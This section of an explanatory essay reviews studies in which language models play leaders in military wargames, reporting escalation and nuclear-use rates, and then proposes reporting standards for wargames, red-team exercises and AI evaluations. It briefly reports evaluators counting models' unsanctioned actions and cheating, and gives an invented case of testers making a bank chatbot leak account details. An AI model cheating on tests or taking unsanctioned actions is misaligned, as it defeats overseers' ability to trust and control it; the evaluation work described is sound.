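Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built one of the first such games in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. It has eight invented countries named after colours, each with a short history and a set of goals loosely based on those of a real country. Some want to change the world order, while others want to preserve it. One language model plays all eight countries, with a separate prompt for each, and each prompted copy is called a "nation agent". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts this design to other models, conflicts and actions.

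The game lasts 14 turns, each representing a day. At the start of a turn, every agent receives descriptions of all the countries, a record of past actions, and recent changes in figures such as military capacity. It writes a short private assessment, then chooses up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. It can also send messages. Fixed rules update the figures, and a second language model, called the world model, does part of an umpire's job by describing the consequences. All the agents see the actions and consequences at the same time, and the next turn begins.

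To compare games, Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level *x* a score of 2^*x* − 4: −2 points for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for a nuclear attack. The escalation score is each country's total, averaged over the eight countries. Under these weights, one nuclear attack cancels out thirty acts of de-escalation. The weights are a judgment call, and the researchers also calculated results under two other weightings.

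### What ten runs per condition showed in 2024

Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, a start just after one country had invaded another, and a start just after a cyberattack. They ran each of the 15 combinations ten times. These are the average escalation scores for two of the scenarios, with the margins of their 95% intervals:

| Model | Neutral start | After an invasion | Nuclear share of actions, neutral start |
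|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 ± 2.9 | 21.9 ± 3.1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 ± 2.2 | 11.8 ± 2.0 | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 ± 1.6 | 6.7 ± 1.4 | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 ± 0.6 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 ± 3.0 | 20.0 ± 2.7 | 7.1% |

Ten runs were enough to show that GPT-3.5 escalated more than GPT-4, but not to show clearly that an invasion made any of the models more aggressive. If the margins reflect the variation among the ten games, GPT-3.5's scores had a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, so a single neutral game could easily have scored 16 or 26. In some games, the score also rose by more than half in one turn.

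GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions, used nuclear weapons far more than the other models. A simulated leader's restraint therefore depends partly on how a company trained the model, an influence with no obvious counterpart in a real cabinet.

A fixed list of actions makes games easy to score, but real advisers write their recommendations in their own words. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president during a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 possible pairs using BERTScore, which represents the meaning of each word (or part of a word) in context as numbers, then matches it to the closest one in the other text. Their inconsistency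 score is one minus BERTScore, averaged over the pairs, and ranges from 0 for identical texts to around 1 for unrelated ones.

The researchers checked the measure on ordinary questions and answers. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the words and sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. All five models scored higher than rewording alone would produce. One pair of GPT-4's answers, for instance, scored 0.73. One answer advised the president to withdraw a damaged destroyer and send no more troops for now, while the other advised spending $200 million to speed up automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons.

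Lower temperatures reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it, even at 0.2. Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and varied the prompt instead. Twenty rewordings with the same meaning produced about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2 with a fixed prompt, and less for GPT-4. By these results, rewording matters less than temperature at any normal setting, although the paper's abstract suggests it can matter more. Bigger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, had about the same effect as temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8 for most models.

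A weakness of BERTScore as a measure of decisions is that it treats all differences in meaning alike. Two peaceful plans that use different diplomatic channels may score as far apart as a blockade and a ceasefire.

### Simulated experts and real ones

Neither experiment measured how closely the models resemble people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving the same Taiwan Strait game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models. The teams advised the US president in two moves. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. For each set-up, a model played 80 games, ten in each of eight versions of the scenario. In each game, it wrote the discussion among all six members of a simulated team, then stated the team's decision.

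The models' choices overlapped a good deal with the experts'. Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to people. With 48 human games and 80 simulated ones, the study would often have missed a gap of 20 percentage points.

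The models did somewhat better at reproducing the effects of changes to the scenario. The experts' responses depended on whether China was seeking to escalate, but not detectably on the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5's responses also changed with the crew's training, so an analyst who relied on it would have reported an effect that the experts didn't show.

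Lamparth and colleagues gave simulated team members ages, careers and other traits drawn from the real participants, and found that changing the mix made no statistically significant difference to any action. They still found no significant difference when they described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath. This is the most damaging result for anyone hoping to replace human players. The simulated discussions were also implausibly polite, with members rarely disagreeing even when the prompt told them to.

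Simulating ten differently described teams was therefore close to simulating one team ten times. Differences between groups are a large part of what repeated games with human players measure, and the simulation left most of them out. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a game about racing to develop AI, in which recent models adopted more extreme strategies than people did.

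### Newer models, and three answers about one of them

The models from 2024 have since been replaced, and their successors may behave better as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions formed a 30-step ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew.

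Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.06 for each model's change, even if every game is treated as independent. Payne's stronger evidence is that GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 to 900 on a ladder that ends at 1,000. However, Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Each pair of models also played only six games, spread over seven scenarios. This left few if any exact repeats, so the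 tournament provides little evidence of how one match-up would vary by chance.

Random accidents built into the rules also affected the outcomes. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower step and the software raised it. Someone counting only the outcomes would have recorded these accidents as the model's decisions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) is at the other extreme in size, with 151 scenarios written by two international relations experts. Eight models answered single multiple-choice questions instead of playing a game. They answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

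The inconsistency that Shrivastava and colleagues found has persisted. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear attacks most often, though in under 2% of its answers.

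Changing the country the models advised also changed their answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be good strategy, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling scenarios, which is right because the hundreds of thousands of answers cover only 76 invented crises.

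*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of a fixed game. The model advises a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent has none, and a launch guarantees victory. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies:

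| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer a single question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play a long game against another model or itself | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Play a game that ends on a known turn | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

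These results could all be correct. The tasks differ, and so do the units, since a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question offers one. GPT-5.2 therefore has no single rate of nuclear use, and running any one of the experiments a thousand times would not have predicted the results of the others.

A small change in instructions can have a large effect. In the scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt. When Touchent added an order to do all its thinking and writing in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an order to think in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. The 95% intervals for the two English versions are 25–58% and 79–98%. Each interval reflects only the variation between runs of one prompt, so an analyst who had tested one version could not have used its interval to predict the rate for the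 other.

### Five hundred simulated games or twelve human ones?

Suppose a government wants to know how often its officials would escalate in a certain crisis, and the true rate, which nobody knows, is 30%. A language model playing the officials escalates 60% of the time.

| | Games that escalated | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated officials | 300 of 500 | 60% | 56–64% |
| Human officials | 4 of 12 | 33% | 14–61% |

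The simulation gives a narrower interval than the human games, but only the human games' interval includes the true value. On a briefing slide, the simulation's interval would look far more scientific. Running more simulated games would only narrow it further around the wrong figure, as happens with unrepresentative human players.

To weigh the two methods fairly, one has to combine bias with random error. For a true rate *p*, a model bias *b* and *n* human games, unlimited simulation has a typical error of *b*, while the human games have a typical error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The two are equal when

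*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *b*²

With a true rate of 30%, unlimited simulated games are worth this many human ones:

| Bias of the model | Equivalent number of human games |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 2 |
| 20 points | 5 |
| 10 points | 21 |
| 5 points | 84 |

A model whose results were within five points of those of real officials would be worth more human games than most wargaming programmes could afford to run. But confirming that it was that close would take about 320 human games, and an organiser who had those would no longer need the simulation for that scenario.

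Calibrating the model against human games therefore helps only if its bias stays about the same in scenarios that no people have played. Payne makes calibration a condition of using simulated games as a strategic tool. But if one extra sentence about language can move a launch rate by 53 points, a correction learned from one prompt may not work for another. The newer studies also provide little to calibrate against. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their questions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a bargaining game about Greenland, did not complete all of its 3,840 planned games and suggests having students or experts play the same game next.

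### What simulated players are good for

Supporters reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that wargames have uses besides predicting what people will do. Lamparth and colleagues, despite their warnings, note that models could let governments test a wider range of deterrence strategies and ways to avoid accidental escalation. Payne similarly suggests using thousands of games to explore how crises might unfold.

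Exploring branches works because a strategy can be worth knowing about however rarely it appears. If one simulated game in 300 reveals that a player can cut off an island's fuel by pressuring insurers instead of sinking ships, experts can judge whether the idea is sound. The 1-in-300 rate doesn't measure how likely the strategy is in a real conflict, and strategies that never appear may still be possible. Models that never make concessions, as in Payne's games, will leave whole branches unexplored.

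Organisers can also use simulated players to find and fix faults in a design before 200 people take a day off work to play it. A few dozen simulated games may show that the turn limit is too short, that two rules contradict each other, or that a loophole like the one in the NAVTAG naval game lets one side win every time. But the organisers have to check that the model has understood the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* warns that a model can recite the rules correctly and still lose track of the current position, and that presenting the same game in an equivalent form can change what the model does later.

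Language models may be most useful for choosing which assumptions to test with human players. The CSIS team identified 25 assumptions that mattered in its Taiwan game but could run the game only 24 times. Simulated players could play the base scenario and 25 versions with one assumption changed, a hundred times each, in 2,600 games. The organisers could then give their human players the few versions that made the largest difference. This would miss assumptions that matter only in combination, and the results would still show how the model responds to each assumption, not how people do. A simulation of the experts' game would have singled out crew training if GPT-3.5 had played it, but would not have singled out the players' personalities with any model. Organisers should therefore not drop an assumption merely because it made no difference to simulated players.

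*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) sensibly distinguishes training and educational games, where a simulated character mainly has to be plausible and responsive, from simulations that support predictions, which have to match how people really behave. A model can play an angry foreign minister well enough for a class of cadets without helping to predict what the minister would do.

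Some studies aim to measure the model's own behaviour. Rivera and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues both worry about governments relying on AI advice in a crisis. If a ministry plans to use a particular model as an adviser, simulated runs test the actual adviser, and running hundreds of them is worthwhile. The runs should vary the wording, language and scenario, and use the same instructions and tools the ministry will use.

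### Combining human and simulated games

More ambitiously, organisers might use a few human games to correct many simulated ones. Suppose they write 200 scenarios and have a model play each one many times, while human teams play 12 of them, chosen at random, once each. The model escalates in 60% of its games overall and in 66% of its games on the 12 shared scenarios. The human teams escalate in 4 of their 12 games, or 33%, which is 33 points less than the model on the same scenarios. Subtracting that gap from the model's overall 60% gives an estimate of 27% for people across all 200 scenarios.

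This estimate is right on average however biased the model is, because the human games measure the bias. The simulation helps by showing that the 12 chosen scenarios were slightly more dangerous than usual. It helps more when the scenarios that are more dangerous in simulated games are also more dangerous in human games. If the two are unrelated, the correction only adds noise.

Even a model that ranked scenarios perfectly would not account for differences between runs of the same scenario. In an earlier example, a third of the variance in outcomes lay between scenarios and the rest between runs of the same scenario. If human wargames were like that, the model could remove only that third, which would make 12 human games about as informative as 18. This would help when each game needs a room full of officials, but it is far from the hundreds of games that simulation seems to make possible.

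No wargame study seems to have measured such a gain. The closest evidence comes from research on leadership. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a survey of how researchers check simulated participants against people, describes a laboratory study in which people led both teams of AI agents and randomly assigned human groups. Leaders who did well with the AI agents tended to do well with the human groups, with a correlation of 0.81.

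That result suggests that people could keep the roles under study while models fill the other seats. An organiser with twelve experienced officials could have each lead a separate simulated cabinet and get twelve outcomes instead of two or three. But the correlation shows only that AI teams can help to rank leaders, not that a simulated cabinet would push its leader towards war as often as a human one would. The polite discussions in Lamparth and colleagues' games suggest that it might not do so at all.

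## How should the variability of an exercise be reported?

If a newspaper reports that "the red team broke the system in 40% of tests", a reader can't tell whether the team ran five tests or five thousand, or what counted as breaking the system. The organisers knew both when they wrote their report, and could have included most of the missing information in a few extra lines.

### A reporting checklist

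Ten items are enough for a reader to judge most red-team and scenario exercises:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Question | The quantity the team wanted to estimate, and which analyses it planned before seeing the data |
| Runs | How many the team started, finished, repeated and discarded, with reasons |
| Conditions | What stayed the same between runs and what changed, including by accident |
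| Outcomes | The result of every run, as well as any average |
| Uncertainty | The interval, how the team calculated it, and which sources of variation it covers |
| Counting rule | The number of attempts at each goal, and how they combine into a rate |
| Judge | Who or what scored the attempts, and how often the judge was wrong on each system |
| Participants | The number of people and teams, their experience, and how the organisers recruited and paid them |
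| AI system | The exact version, settings, instructions, tools, computing budget and test dates |
| Records | Which logs exist, who holds them and who may read them |

Organisers may have a good reason to discard a run, such as a server outage, but they should still report it so that readers can check the arithmetic. *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames* (Wilden, Nasim and colleagues, 2023) describes a literature search that found 53 documents. The researchers report discarding 15, then another 23, and keeping 14, which leaves one unaccounted for. Readers can spot the slip only because the researchers listed their exclusions. It hardly matters in that search, but a run missing from an exercise with ten runs could be the only failure.

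Listing every outcome is easy for a small exercise, because ten numbers fit on one line. The list also shows how the outcomes are spread, which an average does not. An average of 6 goals out of 20 could come from ten runs that each met between 5 and 7, or from five runs that met none and five that met 12. A company might release the first system with a warning but hold back the second until it understood what had happened in the bad runs. For hundreds of runs, a histogram and a downloadable file can provide the same information.

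A report should briefly explain what an interval covers. "95% interval, calculated by resampling the attack goals" is enough for a statistician, but most readers also need to be told that another red team's result could easily fall outside the interval.

### The headline, rewritten

Here is a full account of an invented exercise that could have produced the 40% headline:

> Three testers from one security firm tried to make a bank's chatbot break the bank's rules. They drew 50 attack goals at random from a list of 400 and tried each goal five times between 9 and 13 March 2026, using the version and settings that customers had that week. They met 20 of the 50 goals (40%) at least once, which gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 54% for the whole list (Wilson's formula). Overall, 14% of attempts succeeded (8% to 20%, allowing for the repeated attempts at each goal), and the testers met 12 of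 the 20 goals only once in five tries. For 3 of the 20 goals, the chatbot revealed a fictional customer's account details, and for the other 17 it gave financial advice that the bank forbids. A language model judged all 250 replies and flagged 43 as successes. Two people read those 43 and rejected 8, then read 100 of the other 207 and found no missed successes. Server errors interrupted 12 further attempts, which the testers repeated. No other team has tried these goals, so the intervals do not cover differences between testers. A more skilled team might do better, and a later version of the chatbot might behave differently.

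Many people would take the original headline to mean that an attack has a 40% chance of working, nearly three times the rate for a single attempt. The headline also doesn't show that most of the successes involved bad advice and only a few exposed private data.

The full paragraph is too long for a headline. A fair short version would be "Testers got a bank chatbot to break its rules on 20 of 50 goals, with five tries at each". This gives the counting rule and the size of the test but leaves out the intervals and the judge, which readers can look up.

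### Reporting standards from simulation

Computer simulation has had the same problem, because published models often lack the details another team would need to rebuild them. *Strengthening the reporting of empirical simulation studies* (2018) cites surveys that show this. One covered 27 papers with system dynamics models, which track quantities such as a company's staff as they rise and fall. Sixteen of the papers contained no equations, and only eight gave the numbers needed to reproduce the main result. Another survey found that none of 114 simulation studies of mobile networks gave details of the random number generator.

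Asking the original researchers doesn't always help. In one test, two experienced teams tried to reproduce the results of a well-known forecasting paper. The teams could reproduce each other's results but not the paper's, even after its authors had answered their questions.

The usual remedy is a standard list of things to report. Ecologists developed one for agent-based models called ODD (overview, design concepts and details). The overview gives the model's purpose and general logic, the design concepts include the role of chance, and the details cover the starting conditions and data. Having a standard doesn't ensure that people follow it, though. In a survey of 2,367 papers on agent-based models, only 7% used ODD.

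*Strengthening the reporting of empirical simulation studies* introduced another standard, STRESS, which has 20 items in six sections: objectives, logic, data, experimentation, implementation and access to the code. For a model with random elements, researchers should state how many times they ran it, how they made the runs independent and how they generated the random numbers. They should also describe the model in words even if they publish its code, because others may not have the right software or find the code easy to follow.

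Organisers can adapt most of this for a wargame. The logic section would cover the rules and the method of adjudication, the data section the forces and weapons, and the experimentation section the starting position, the number of turns and the number of plays. But both standards are for computer models, so organisers have to add information about the players and umpires themselves. A good record includes the umpires' reasoning, which NATO Allied Command Transformation calls critical to capture along with the results of adjudication.

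The STRESS guidelines also distinguish three ways in which a result can be reproduced. A second team might find the same order, for example that system A is safer than system B. It might get similar figures for each system, which is harder. Or it might find that the results respond in the same way when the assumptions change. Organisers should say which of these they expect, because a second red team could easily find the same order but different figures.

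For similar figures, the guidelines suggest that the second team's average should fall within the first team's confidence interval. That is slightly too strict. Even if two studies are the same size and measure exactly the same thing, the second average will fall outside the first study's 95% interval about 17% of the time, because both averages vary by chance. A better check is a confidence interval for the difference between the two averages.

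A complete report can still describe a bad model. STRESS does not require evidence that the model matches reality, though it recommends including some.

### Keeping chance apart from assumptions

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions and seeing how much the results change. Its results belong in a separate table or separate rows, because uncertainty about an assumption is different from chance variation between runs.

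Suppose that analysts simulate an invasion 100 times under each of three assumptions about the defenders' missiles:

| Assumed missile accuracy | Landings that failed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 | 13–29% |
| Medium | 50 of 100 | 40–60% |
| High | 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| All runs together | 150 of 300 | 44–56% |

The bottom row has a narrower interval than the medium row, but it is the least useful row in the table. Missile accuracy has some true value that the analysts don't know, and it doesn't change at random from one war to the next. If that value is low, the defenders will usually lose. Running each version 10,000 times would shrink all four intervals but leave the analysts just as uncertain about the missiles.

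The pooled 50% also depends on the choice to run each version equally often, a choice that had nothing to do with missiles. An expert who gives low accuracy a 60% probability, medium 30% and high 10% would expect 35% of landings to fail. Analysts who give a single figure should state the weights and who chose them. Otherwise, it is better to give the three rows and say that the failure rate depends on missile accuracy.

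Organisers of live wargames can report their results in a table with one row for each scenario and one column for each kind of ending, like the table from the CSIS Taiwan games. Each cell gives the number of plays of that scenario that ended that way. Readers can then see when a scenario was played only once, which a percentage would hide. Organisers who can run only three plays can still list the assumptions they never tested.

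### Rating the evidence from a wargame

Many wargames end with a list of insights that a scorecard can't capture, such as "the brigade ran short of drones before it ran short of ammunition". Organisers need a way to say how far to trust each one.

*A Technical Overview of the Evidence Framework Approach* (Pearce, 2018) describes the system that the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) developed. Analysts rate the evidence on five factors and its validity on four, giving each factor a mark from 1 (best) to 4. Pearce admits that this order may seem counter-intuitive, but the designers wanted to make people think about the evidence and stop them assuming that anything short of the top mark is a failure.

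| Factor | What the analysts consider |
|---|---|
| *Evidence* | |
| Comprehensiveness | How much of the problem the study covered, including its uncertainties |
| Relevance | How closely the sources fit the question, and how far the findings go beyond the assumptions |
| Objectivity | How thoroughly reviewers challenged the sources and findings |
| Quantity | How many different methods and sources support the finding, or how good a record a single method has |
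| Consistency | How well the finding fits other evidence, and whether the team considered other explanations |
| *Validity* | |
| Face | Whether the people who know the problem recognise it in the study |
| Criterion | Whether the study examined the things of interest directly or used suitable substitutes |
| Construct | Whether it represented causes and mechanisms adequately |
| Content | Whether it was broad, deep and detailed enough to support the conclusions |

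The evidence marks total between 5 (best) and 20, and this total sets the "warrant" of a finding. A strong warrant means further analysis is unlikely to change the finding, and a moderate one means it may. The validity marks total between 4 and 16. A final table combines the two totals into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Pearce warns against reading these levels as probabilities.

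In one army project, analysts spent a morning rating ten insights from a wargame. They gave one insight a strong warrant because it had also come up in other studies and scenarios, and they gave a new insight a weaker warrant. Based on these ratings, the customer decided that the first insight needed no further analysis.

Rating each insight separately is the best feature of the system, since a single game can confirm an old idea and suggest a doubtful new one. The totals are more questionable, because a finding with marks of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4 has the same total as one with 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, although the first has two serious weaknesses. Pearce acknowledges that nobody has established whether the factors deserve equal weight. Organisers should therefore publish the separate marks.

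The marks are also no substitute for the number of runs, because a single play can score well on quantity if the method has a good track record, and a finding can look consistent because several games shared the same rules and players. Having two groups of analysts rate the same insights independently would be an obvious check, but Pearce describes no such test. Pearce is also inconsistent about how well established the system is, calling all three tables mature in the summary but writing in the conclusion that the validity and confidence tables still need practical experience to show their usefulness.

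*Rapid assessment and review of simulation modelling* (Glover and Pearce, 2020) later adapted the framework for people who review simulation models, and *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, describes a version for wargames. Before designing a game, the hub's staff agree with the person commissioning it on the necessary quality, validity and confidence. Afterwards they rate what they achieved, and the final report includes the ratings and any caveats. Setting the standard first makes it harder for either side to decide after seeing the result that one play was enough.

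### What defence departments know about their own games

A report is of little use if other people can't find it. GAO reviewed the US Department of Defense's analytic wargames from 2017 to 2021 and found that access was often the problem. The organisations that run the games use various quality frameworks, which share 13 principles. But wargamers faced barriers to getting data from other games, even though the department had set up a repository for such information after 2015. They also did not share information about upcoming games, and the armed services had no standard education or qualifications for wargamers.

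No single office oversees wargaming across the department, so two commands could play similar scenarios in the same year and never learn that they had, in effect, repeated each other's exercise. They would then gain no confidence from results that agreed, and would not know they had a problem if the results disagreed.

GAO made ten recommendations, including better management of wargame data, more sharing of information about planned games, and a study of whether standard qualifications would be worth their cost. The department agreed with all ten, but carrying them out is harder because most games are secret and each sponsor can use the results as it sees fit.

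Combining games would also require comparable records. IDA, an American defence research organisation, has developed a five-phase framework for drawing conclusions from many separate defence events. Analysts first write down the original question, record any changes to it and define their terms. They then set criteria for which events to include. If a report omits the rules or the players, analysts have to guess whether the event meets those criteria.

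Published research on the subject is thin. Wilden and colleagues found no universal method for analysing or benchmarking wargames, and argue that this makes results harder to reproduce. They describe a vicious circle in which scientists don't publish wargame results because few results are available to build on. Their search found fourteen papers in ten years, which is not many for a method that governments use to plan wars, even though the search understates the amount of work because it covered one database from 2012 onwards and could not find secret games.

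### What AI evaluators report

Reporting on AI systems is uneven, and some of the best examples concern embarrassing results. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, broke down its count of unsanctioned actions by model and disclosed the faulty prompt that affected some runs.

The institute's graph of results on its simulated company network is less helpful because its bands stretch from the worst result to the best, so their width depends partly on the number of runs. Showing a confidence interval and a dot for every run would avoid that problem.

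When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it published an estimate for each way of scoring cheating, so readers who disagree with its usual rule can still use the report. By contrast, *ORAgentBench* reports only one run for most of its agents.

AI developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Many of the comparisons in these documents would be easier to judge if they included simple counts, because readers can't check a bare claim that one model is "significantly safer". In the simulation that Socket cites, for example, GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. If both models did the same number of tasks and the flags were independent, the gap is nearly four standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. But if 50 of Sol's flags came from repeated runs of one task, the evidence would be much weaker. Readers could tell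 whether this had happened if the developer also reported how many different tasks produced a flag.

A system card could also say in one line whether its results describe performance on the test's own questions or on similar questions in general, a distinction NIST makes. The choice can greatly change the width of the interval. For GPT-4.1 in Zhou and colleagues' study, the interval for new problems was more than four times as wide as the one for the test's own problems.

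### When full reporting is costly

Secrecy is the most common objection to publishing details, and often a good one, but a restricted report can still include them. An official cleared to read that an invasion failed can also read that the analysts played it twice. For work that has to leave out confidential data, *Strengthening the reporting of empirical simulation studies* suggests publishing invented data so that others can check whether they have rebuilt the model correctly. Another option is to have an independent reviewer inspect the full version and publish a summary of the findings. The paper advises against publishing if readers can't understand or verify what is new without the secret part.

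Red-team logs can contain attacks that still work. An organisation can withhold the prompts and still publish the number of successes for each goal, the judge's error rates and a general description of the methods. It can release more once the developer has fixed the weakness, although the same attack may still work on other systems.

Withholding the prompts can hide errors. Only because they had the requests could Chouldechova and colleagues discover that OpenAI's policy allowed some that were supposedly forbidden. Erdem's logs similarly showed that apparent refusals by Claude were server errors. The summary figures would have looked normal in both cases, so at least one outside reviewer should see everything, including the discarded runs.

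Detailed records can also change how people play. NATO Allied Command Transformation notes that some players refuse to make decisions in a wargame because they fear being judged for a wrong one. Organisers can reduce that fear by recording each player's role and experience but not their name, though colleagues in a small ministry may still guess who made a decision.

The hardest pressure to resist may come from sponsors, who usually want a single answer quickly. The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub shares preliminary findings within two or three days of a game and typically delivers the formal report after two to four weeks. Its staff distinguish unverified first impressions from verified findings. But a minister may act before the formal report arrives, so the first message has to include the number of plays and the main untested assumption.

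One sentence can give the result, the number of plays and an untested assumption. For example, "The landing failed in both plays, but we assumed accurate missiles and have not tested that" is short enough for a minister and gives a fair idea of how much the result could change.
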